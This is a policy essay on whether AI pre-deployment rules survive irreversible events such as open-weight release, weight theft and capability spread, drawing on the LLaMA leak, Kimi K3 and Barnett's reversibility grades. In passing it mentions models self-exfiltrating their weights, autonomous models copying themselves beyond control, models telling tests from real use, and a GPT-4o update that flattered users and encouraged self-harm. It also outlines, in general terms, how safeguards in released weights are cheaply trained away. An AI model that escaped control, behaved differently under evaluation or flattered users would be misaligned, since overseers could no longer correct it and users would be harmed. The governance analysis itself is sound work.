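# AI events that cannot be undone, and what they leave of rules on testing, licensing and access

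## What pre-deployment rules act on

Pre-deployment rules are duties that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model must meet before it releases the model or opens it to users. Some are laws, and others are voluntary commitments by companies. They usually require the model to pass a test, require the developer to obtain a licence, or limit who may use the model. Most of the debate about them concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time, because these are the most likely to help someone mount a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

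All such rules depend on somebody being able to hold the model back. That can stop being possible when a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, a thief copies it, or other companies build something just as capable. If nobody can restore control afterwards through measures any government would plausibly take, the event is irreversible, and a rule about what must happen before release may have little effect. How little depends on what the rule acts on, which in turn depends on how developers make models and how people use them.

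### One model, from training to use

Mistral Large 4, a language model from the Paris company Mistral AI, is a convenient example because it reached the public in two quite different ways within a month. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it has roughly one trillion parameters, or weights. A model is a network of small calculating units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The model learns these numbers in training, when a computer feeds the network enormous quantities of text or images and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake.

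Training a leading AI system is slow and expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures describe leading systems in general, not Mistral's in particular. Training produces a very large file that costs next to nothing to copy. Most of the difficulties with pre-deployment rules come from this gap between the cost of making the file and the cost of copying it.

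Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning can add abilities, and it is also one of the main ways to build in safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Mistral reports that its model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, though news.at's account gives no outside confirmation of the figure. But refusals learned through training are stored in the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can train them away. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

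Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes far less hardware than training. The examples in Mistral's documentation all use eight graphics processors. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) prices a similar setup for an earlier large model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at no less than $200,000 for eight chips at about $25,000 each, before servers and electricity. Few households would spend that, but many companies and universities could, as could a well-funded criminal group. Renting the chips from a cloud provider avoids the upfront cost.

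On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a preview of the model through its API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to Mistral's servers and receive answers. The model was still closed, meaning users could reach it only through Mistral's servers. On 29 October Mistral made it an open-weight model by putting the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for anyone to download. For those 23 days, Mistral had all the powers that Solaiman and colleagues ascribe to whoever hosts a model behind an API. It could monitor use, cap the number of requests, block a customer or shut the service down. It still has those powers over its own service, but none over copies running on other people's machines.

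Özcan and colleagues explain that many developers publish the weights of such models but withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The term "open source", which people often use for these models, therefore claims too much. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of options, from a model that no outsider can access, through chat applications, APIs and fine-tuning on the developer's servers, to downloadable weights with or without the data and code. For pre-deployment rules, the most important distinction in that range is between letting people use or fine-tune a model on the developer's servers and letting them download the weights.

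Events in June 2026 showed what a developer can do before its model crosses that line. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. One order to one company was enough to make both models unavailable to everyone, and lifting it was enough to bring them back. Since 29 October, there has been no one a government could order to disable Mistral Large 4 in this way.

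### Testing, licensing and limits on access

A testing rule requires the developer to find out what a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before users get it. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the usual methods: evaluators check whether the model refuses harmful requests, and "red teams" try to get round the safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions or repeated questioning. Companies still do most of this work internally. Governments have begun to take part, often through voluntary arrangements. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had settled a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities.

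A testing rule works only if testers get access to the model before the public does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for "release gate regulation", predicts that independent testers will need structured access to the model and perhaps the weights themselves. Regulators also need to be able to act on a bad result. Under the same proposal, they could eventually decide whether to authorise deployment, and if the tests did not show acceptable safety, they could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further fine-tuning. All of these remedies require the developer to still control the model. Once a model is on thousands of machines, defenders can still learn a good deal from testing it, but testing can no longer keep the model from anyone.

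Testing before release also depends on the developer being able to repair the model afterwards, because tests miss things. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spend thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. The June order came anyway, apparently because officials had learned of a way round the safeguards, though the company disputed that the flaw was serious. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. The host of a closed model can repair such a fault for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

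Under licensing, a developer may not proceed until an authority permits it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation and considers requiring it at three points: before training, before the release of weights, and before the opening of an API. It models this on US agencies that certify aircraft, approve medicines and license nuclear plants. In one version, the developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to release, before development began. If approval is required before training, the authority decides when there are no weights to publish or steal. If it is required only before release, the weights already exist and someone may already have copied them.

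A licensing rule is only as strong as the authority's power to refuse a licence. That power is weak in the United States, where policy has rested mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let the government ask a judge to halt a dangerous model, which is a power to block rather than a licence. Formal powers can also go unused. The criteria for assessing control over AI deployment in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include records of actual intervention as well as formal approval requirements. Where a rule is voluntary, the company itself decides whether to hold a model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public, and names GPT-6.1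 Astra as a model that the company has held back. Such a refusal can be fully effective, but the company can reverse it whenever it chooses.

Access limits determine who may use a model and how. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. For example, around 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, before anyone else, according to Engadget. A test or a licence applies mainly at one moment, but an access limit must be enforced on every request. It therefore needs a control point, meaning a person, firm or physical resource through which a use of the model must pass. With a closed model, the control point is the server. This makes access limits the most fragile of the three families, since anyone with a complete copy on another machine can ignore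 the list of approved users.

All the families of rules need a developer who still holds the model, a moment of release, and an authority that can say no. A developer holds a model, in this sense, only if nobody else has it apart from hosts that answer to the developer. Mistral still has its weights but can no longer decide who else has them. The moment of release is also an unreliable trigger, because a thief does not announce a release, and hundreds of employees may use a model daily for months before its developer releases anything. A rule triggered only by public release does not cover that period, although the weights already exist and could be stolen.

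### When a rule loses its object

Suppose a law requires developers to submit each frontier model for a 30-day review before release, and lets a regulator refuse permission. A developer ignores the law and posts the weights online. By the end of the week, thousands of machines hold a copy. The regulator can still review the model and conclude that it is too dangerous to release, but it can no longer prevent the release, which was the purpose of the review. It could ask hosting sites to take the file down. Bengio and colleagues note that this is a real obstacle for casual users but does not stop a motivated one.

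The penalty for skipping the review acts on the developer's conduct, and the developer can still be found and fined. A fine will not bring back any copies, but it may well persuade the next developer to wait the 30 days.

A rule that has lost its object is moot. Courts similarly call a case moot when no judgment could still make a practical difference. A pre-deployment rule is moot for a given model if perfect compliance from today, by everyone the rule binds, would change neither who can run the model nor what they can do with it. A particular duty may be moot for a particular model, but a whole statute hardly ever is. In the example, the duty to undergo review is moot for the published model but the penalty is not, and both apply in full to whatever the developer trains next.

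Three other conditions look similar but call for different responses. One is that the rule has been broken, which can happen while it still has something to act on. If the developer in the example had skipped the review but kept the model on its own servers, the regulator could order it to close the service, carry out the review and then decide. A rule can also become moot without being broken by anyone it binds, as when a developer waits the full 30 days, receives permission and loses the weights to a thief a month later.

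A rule is late if it arrives after it would have been most useful. The June order to Anthropic was late because customers were already using both models, but it still worked because the models were on servers the company could switch off. The harm from a late rule depends on what happened during the delay, and the rule becomes moot only if the weights or the capability spread beyond the developer's control in that time.

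Finally, a rule may be merely harder to enforce. Mistral's licence lets people modify Mistral Large 4 and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate agreement with the company. That term still governs what people who hold copies may do. The company can easily find a firm that advertises such a service, but not someone who quietly runs the model on eight chips of their own. Özcan and colleagues illustrate how weak such terms can be with the allegation that Chinese military users adapted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it. This difficulty is a reason to spend more on enforcement or choose an easier target, but no amount of enforcement will revive a moot review.

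Three kinds of event can remove what a pre-deployment rule acts on. The first is public release, in which the developer publishes the model's weights. The second is weight theft, in which outsiders or insiders take a closed model's weights without permission, or self-exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights to computers the developer does not control. The third is the spread of a capability, in which others build an equally capable model without taking the original's weights, sometimes with the help of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

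Anyone judging how a particular event affects a particular law can work through the questions in a fixed order before redrafting the law. The first is whether the event can be undone, because if it can, the original rule may only need enforcing. The second is what that kind of event removes, since more of the law's controls still work after a theft by one group than after a public download. The next step is to look for controls that work without the developer's cooperation, and to sort the law's goals into those it has lost, those it can now serve only weakly and those that remain intact. A rule that could never have prevented the event may still have delayed it, so the value of that delay needs a separate estimate.

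## How to judge whether an event can be undone

After a model is leaked or stolen, officials know little about who has it when they have to judge whether they can regain control of it. Four questions help, and they work best in the order below because a bad answer to an early question often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Are the holders of copies few and known? A developer that runs a model only on its own servers is a single known holder. A file-sharing network may have thousands, and nobody keeps a list.
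2. Can anyone verify deletion? A holder who promises to delete a file may have a second copy. The authority needs either proof or a degree of trust it can live with. If the model runs on a host that obeys orders, switching off the service may be enough.
3. Does any authority have power over every holder? A court can order a company in its own country to hand over a disk, but it has no such power over a foreign intelligence service.
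4. Does the capability return even if every copy disappears? If three other developers are a few months from an equal model, destroying the copies buys those months and little else.

The event is reversible if all four answers are favourable. It is difficult to reverse if an answer is unfavourable but a government could change it by a step it might actually take, such as negotiating for the return of a stolen disk. It is irreversible, meaning almost impossible to reverse, if no plausible measure would change the unfavourable answer. One such answer is enough, because a single surviving copy can be copied any number of times, and recovering the missing copies would not help if a rival has an equally capable model.

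The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 passes the test easily because there was one known holder, it obeyed the order, and nobody had to delete anything. If a criminal group in a friendly country stole a closed model, reversing the theft would be difficult even if the police knew who the thieves were. The police could seize the group's computers but could not be sure that nobody else had received a copy. Public postings, such as Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, fail the first question.

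An event can quickly become harder to undo. A file uploaded by mistake may have two downloaders after ten minutes, both recorded in the host's logs, and two thousand the next day.

### What Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse

The three grades come from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which applies them to fifteen developments that could weaken governments' hold on AI. Peter Barnett based the grades on reasoning about how developers make models and how chips reach their buyers, without new data or a survey. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has a clear position in the debate. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper, the only course without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is for humanity to build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably to use it.

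Barnett asks whether governments will keep the option to restrain AI development, meaning that they could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. This is separate from whether they should use the option. As an example of restrictions that might be sufficient, he uses those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal he co-wrote with Scher, Abecassis and others. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would help people get round the limit. Each state would also let the others check its compliance.

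He then sorts the ways this regime could fail into four groups. Governments may lose track of the chips, for example through smuggling or secret stockpiles. Developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computation, or across many small clusters, so that a limit on large training runs no longer covers them. Somebody may build or release a dangerous model. Politics may also undermine the regime, for example if a country comes to depend on AI or refuses to let inspectors in. The grades vary widely from group to group.

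| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | None |
| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of autonomous models | None | None |
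| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett gives no criteria for the grades, but his arguments suggest two reasons for the entries in the first column. One is that nobody can take back published knowledge. Once researchers publish a more efficient training method, training a dangerous model takes less computation everywhere. Estimates of how fast this requirement falls differ widely. Barnett argues that control through computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough. Inference scaling, or running a model for longer to get better results, raises a similar problem because it can make a model more capable without further training.

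The other reason is that nobody can reliably find and remove every copy of a model. Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, could substantially help to develop a model that would, or could do either after modification. Before anyone trains such a model, a government needs to watch a limited number of large data centres. Afterwards, because running a model takes few chips, it needs to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy. If the model can also acquire computers and copy itself without human help, the remedies become extreme. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet, and warns that even these might fail.

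### Proving that every copy is gone

Developing a dangerous model gets the same grade as releasing it. A developer that has published nothing could presumably delete the weights, but Barnett argues that it might be unable to prove to other states that it had deleted them.

Barnett concludes that verifying the deletion of model weights is an unsolved problem. Training routinely produces many copies, because developers run many instances of the weights on different chips and save checkpoints, or snapshots of the unfinished model, throughout. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole process would not prove that the weights are gone, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct them from side channels, the physical traces that chips give off as they work. The developer could do this far more easily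 than an outsider, since it has the hardware in its own building.

Cryptographers have a more general version of this result. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) starts from the point that nobody can prove they have deleted ordinary digital data, because they could have copied it first. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains that a certificate of deletion can show at most that one copy is gone. Both papers get round this by encoding the data in quantum states, which in general nobody can copy. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) still starts from the fact that a malicious server can always make an undetectable copy of ordinary data. Quantum methods don't help with today's model weights, which are stored as ordinary data that chips must read to run the model.

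*ZK-APEX* (2025) deals with machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Its cryptographic method lets an outsider check that a model's predictions come from the approved version, but it does not cover the physical deletion of the old weights. A regulator could use such a proof to check what a cooperative host was running, but not whether a copy of the old weights was stored elsewhere.

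On a strict reading, the answer to the second question is "no" for every model anyone has trained. In practice, authorities often accept a weaker standard. They can inspect premises, seize drives and question staff under oath, which may be enough when the holder is a company with a lot to lose.

### How far the grades hold

Barnett's grades fit ordinary regulation least well on the question of how much proof an authority needs. He has in mind rival states that must be sure of each other, and he acknowledges that his analysis is less useful to governments willing to accept considerably lower assurance, such as those that rely on legal liability or on companies reporting their own results. A national licensing authority may be in a similar position. If a dangerous model has never left its developer's servers, and the developer obeys orders, the authority could reasonably call the situation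 reversible, or difficult to reverse at worst.

Some of the grades also combine cases that the four questions would separate. Barnett writes that widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be "effectively irreversible", while chips in hidden facilities would be easier to recover given enough political will, but his table lists both as "difficult". A single row also covers both weights that a developer posts publicly and weights that somebody secretly copies. Yet he allows that authorities might be able to stop the weights spreading further if only a limited group had them, although confirming this would be extremely difficult. Under the four questions, the limited group would be graded "difficult" and the public posting "almost impossible".

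Readers can also read too much into the grades. Nobody can reverse an advance in training methods, but a government can respond by lowering its computation limit. Each reduction brings in smaller clusters and makes enforcement more expensive and intrusive, until the limit is too low to enforce. Before that point, the government still has a working rule, though a less convenient one. A "reversible" grade, on the other hand, can create a false sense of security. The paper marks two reversible developments, refusal of international verification and subversion of chip monitoring, as possible direct causes of a dangerous model being developed. A government could in principle reverse either, but perhaps not before somebody had trained the model.

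MIRI's preference for restraint is a weak reason to doubt the claims about copying, because the cryptographic work supports them independently. It matters more when weighing Barnett's view of how much assurance governments need, since someone who expects a catastrophe will demand more proof than someone who expects a rise in fraud.

Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return for governments to watch for. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a planned model will be able to do once its developer trains it, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. Governments may recognise a threshold only after crossing it, so he advises them to act early.

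Acting early also has risks. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports building the ability to restrain AI, but warns that international restraint could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian regimes or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Barnett's recommendations, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report capabilities, impose little burden compared with a halt. The lack of a visible threshold is a good reason to take precautions like these, but a weaker reason to impose more burdensome restrictions.

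### The LLaMA leak of 2023

LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, shows how the answers can change over a few months. In *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, Meta (2023) offered the model under a noncommercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, subject to case-by-case approval. Meta therefore knew who the authorised holders were, but there may have been many, since it later reported more than 100,000 requests for access. Each approved researcher could download a full copy, so Meta already had to trust them to delete it, although the licence gave Meta a legal claim against anyone who broke its terms. The right grade for undoing the release was "difficult" even before anything had gone wrong.

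A week later the weights were public. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, dates the leak to 3 March, when somebody posted a link to a torrent on the message board 4chan. People who use a torrent download pieces of the file from one another, so Meta had no central server to close. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked version with the official one and told The Verge that they matched (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*). Once the file had spread, nobody could list everyone who held a copy, and no authority had power over all of them. The grade had moved to "almost impossible", probably within days.

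Meta still tried to contain the spread. Users had put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and *Runaway LLaMA* records that the company filed takedown requests. In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) complained about one repository, or project page, and added that most of the copies derived from it probably infringed its rights too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, but this had no effect on people who had downloaded the torrent and never used GitHub. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution had already said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model was still relatively closed to the general public but accessible to "every malicious actor that seeks it out".

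In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how many researchers the company had approved and what it had done to track the model's distribution, including any takedown notices. Their questions are close to the first and third in the test. The senators did not expect a recall, and wrote that open models like LLaMA, once released, would "always be available to bad actors".

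Meta itself answered the fourth question on 18 July, when it released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use and this time published the weights deliberately (Meta, 2023). Even if the company had destroyed every leaked copy of the first model in March, anyone could have had its successor four and a half months later. The leak may itself have helped to bring the capability back, since Meta might not have published Llama 2's weights without it.

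### When a released model stops mattering

Nobody recalled LLaMA after it leaked, but it is hard to argue that this matters much today. In February 2023 Simon Willison (2023), a software blogger, highlighted Meta's point that the 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single graphics processor. In November 2026 he was writing about a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.8, running on his laptop. Even when the leak was new, there was reason to doubt that it would do great harm. The Verge reported that most people lacked the hardware to run the largest version. It also quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who said that a wave of malicious use of language models had been predicted but that they knew of no documented cases.

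One objection to asking whether an event can be undone is that, if better models and defences overtake every released model within a year or two, being unable to recall one may do very little harm.

The objection is strongest where attackers and defenders both keep improving, as in computer security. Suppose a released model can find a certain kind of flaw in software. Defenders with a newer model can find and repair the same flaws, and after a while the old model finds little that still works. The threat depends on how capable attackers are relative to defenders, so a model that doesn't improve becomes less dangerous as defenses get better. But defenders have to get the better tools and install the repairs, and a hospital that never updates its server remains exposed to the old model. Bengio and colleagues also regard the balance between offensive and defensive uses of AI as uncertain, so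 nobody should assume that defenders will win.

The objection fails when the help needed to cause a harm stays the same. Suppose a model can guide an untrained person through every step of making a particular pathogen. Making that pathogen does not get harder when a better model comes out, so the old model can still provide all the help the person needs. Newer models reduce the danger only if somebody uses them to build a defence against that pathogen, such as a vaccine or better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio and colleagues list DNA screening among the measures that could make societies more resilient, but find little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related risks. The old model may also become more capable, because its holders can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools.

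The effect of a model being overtaken also depends on what overtakes it. If a better open-weight model replaces an old one, the old one no longer adds any marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what would exist without it, but the dangerous ability is at least as easy to get as before. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk from successive releases can build up to a large total, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

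The release of LLaMA could not be undone, but the model turned out not to be very dangerous. Its history is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a model that could help someone develop a pathogen were released just as irreversibly. For that kind of ability, it is sensible to assume that the danger lasts until somebody can name the defence that ended it.

### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to declare an event final too early. A government that hears a model "is out" may assume that the copies can't be recovered and stop looking for them. If only three people with one server held the model, the government has missed a chance to recover it and may have given them time to make the event irreversible. A company that wants fewer rules also has an interest in saying that control is already lost, so governments should check the claim as they would any other, starting by requesting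 the download logs.

The opposite mistake is to act as if a model can be recalled when it cannot. A law might order a developer to "withdraw" an open-weight model within 48 hours of discovering a danger. The developer could comply by taking down its download page, and the regulator could close the case, but everyone who already had the weights would still have them. Law-abiding users would lose access, while the people the order was meant to stop would keep using the model. Worse, officials who believed the recall had worked might put off other measures, such as warning the operators of vulnerable systems or tightening the screening of DNA orders.

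In the first hours after a leak, an authority often cannot tell whether the copies can be recovered. Trying to recover them usually takes little effort at that stage, and the authority can prepare for failure at the same time. The attempt is worth continuing while investigators can still name who holds the copies. Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice 17 days after its LLaMA model leaked. The notice may have kept some casual users away, but a government that had relied on it to restore the approval process would have had no plan for the people who downloaded the torrent on the first night.

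## Public release of model weights

Meta lost control of LLaMA through a leak, but most developers of open-weight models give up control on purpose. A planned release often breaks no rule, so an authority that wants something from the developer has to require it before the release.

### What a developer can no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, and reports that it was downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. The number of holders is probably much smaller, since one company's servers may download the same file many times. But if evaluators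 had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could not have reversed the release.

The host of a closed model can monitor use, cap requests, block customers and shut the service down. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that it can spot unusual activity, investigate abuse and update the safeguards. If the weights are released, the host loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy.

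Some of these powers depend on every request passing through the developer's server, so they no longer apply to a copy once somebody downloads it. Others depend on how many people hold the model and whether they cooperate, so they weaken over days or months.

| Power | Over the first downloaded copy | As copies spread |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | Ends | The developer sees a shrinking share of all use |
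| Limiting requests and banning accounts | Ends | A banned user can switch to any outside copy |
| Repairing faults | Depends on the holder installing the repair | Fewer holders hear of the repair, and it may not fit altered versions |
| Withdrawing the model | Ends | Closing the download page stops fewer people, because others have reposted the file |
| Knowing who holds the model | Download logs may still identify the holder | Reposting makes the logs incomplete |
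| Enforcing the licence | The terms still apply | Violators become harder to find |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw a model as "lost permanently" on release. This is right for powers that depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Other powers fade gradually after release and are worth using quickly, particularly if the developer discovers a serious fault that day.

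Releasing the weights also lets people make many altered versions of a model. They fine-tune it, merge it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or connect it to software tools, then post the results for others to alter again. Toh and Jain point out that a safety evaluation of the original gives little information about these versions, which nobody has to test before using them. A test required by law before release may therefore be accurate for the original model but not cover the versions that the most dangerous users run. Casper and colleagues recommend also testing what the model can do after deliberate tampering.

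*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) groups people by how well they can exploit a downloaded model: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own. Altering the largest models takes so much hardware and expertise that only the better-equipped groups are likely to manage it. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and repost it, and ordinary users can then download the unsafe version. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

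A developer can repair or withdraw a model until it publishes the weights, and releasing the model in stages keeps those options open for longer. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, released GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A pre-deployment rule for open-weight models could require a similar sequence, which would give a regulator time to act on what users and testers find before the weights are public.

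### Whether safeguards can survive release

A developer may still release a closed model after bad test results. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. Casper and colleagues explain that people who run an open-weight model themselves can switch off filters and other external tools, leaving only the safeguards that training built into the weights.

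Safeguards built into open-weight models are usually weak, because anyone who holds the weights can train them away. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with prompts designed to get around its refusals. It cautioned that users who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and altering a model with trillions of parameters would cost more, but the price would have to rise enormously to deter a well-funded group.

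OpenAI assumed this weakness when it tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, adapted the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with other open and closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives some of the results. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Other open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI released the model even though, according to Zhang, it had concluded that doing so could add new biological capabilities.

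A worst-case test of this kind is more useful to a regulator than a test of the model's refusals, because it estimates what a determined user could get out of the weights. But the estimate depends on the quality of the attack used in the test. Somebody with better data or a newer training method may get more out of the same weights two years later, when the developer can no longer respond. The test also measured only answers to questions, and good answers may not lead to successful laboratory work.

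A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological threats from their models' training text. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training but also discarded many harmless documents. According to Tse and colleagues, recent studies have found that models trained on filtered data resist later attempts to add the dangerous knowledge far better than models given safeguards after training. The studies found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

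Filtering does not stop someone who already has a dangerous document from giving it to the model and asking for help in using it. Its effectiveness also seems to depend on how developers apply it, since Casper and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. It appears to work best when developers remove a whole area of science, but it works less well for narrow scientific topics or for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Computer security is especially difficult because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Filtering is thus most promising against biological weapons, where a released model is also likely to stay dangerous for longest.

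Other researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove from a finished model. One approach, unlearning, trains the model to forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, and that very little further training has defeated some of the best methods. Casper and colleagues think that sufficient fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome. A safeguard that takes months and a specialist team to remove would still stop many people.

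*Fool's Gold* (2026) tests a defence meant to deceive attackers who strip out a model's safeguards. The model's harmful answers should then contain errors serious enough to make them useless. An AI judge assessed the answers, and a human expert who did not know which came from defended models then checked 140 of them. The expert could not reach a verdict on 39 and agreed with the judge on 72% of the rest. The judge had missed 17 of the 22 fatal errors that the expert found in answers from undefended models, but only 6 of 39 in those from defended ones, which made the defence look better than it was. Correcting for the judge's mistakes roughly halved the measured benefit. Some of the defended models also did worse on harmless biology questions. A deliberate error could mislead a legitimate scientist as easily as an attacker, so developers would need to show that the defence stays inactive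 in ordinary use.

Regulators cannot yet treat a safeguard in released weights as equivalent to one on a developer's server. A licensing authority can reasonably give some credit for filtered training data, particularly in biology, but it should give very little for trained refusals.

### Kimi K3

The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) announced that Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, and the notice described its overall intelligence as close to that of the leading closed models. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. This left up to eleven days in which people could use Kimi K3 and Moonshot could still change it, limit it or cancel the release of the weights.

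Two governments used that time to test the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the weights. In one test, ExploitBench, models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores as 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field, and 76.2% for the leading US models. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

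The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

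The assessment was preliminary and covered only computer security. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms, so a real company would probably be harder to attack. But even before the release, while Kimi K3 was still on a hosted service, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of the offensive work.

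Moonshot published the weights on Monday 27 July, as promised. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported the next day that developers anywhere could now use, copy, modify and distribute the model. Few people own computers that could run it, but Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that large hosting companies were expected to offer it as a service.

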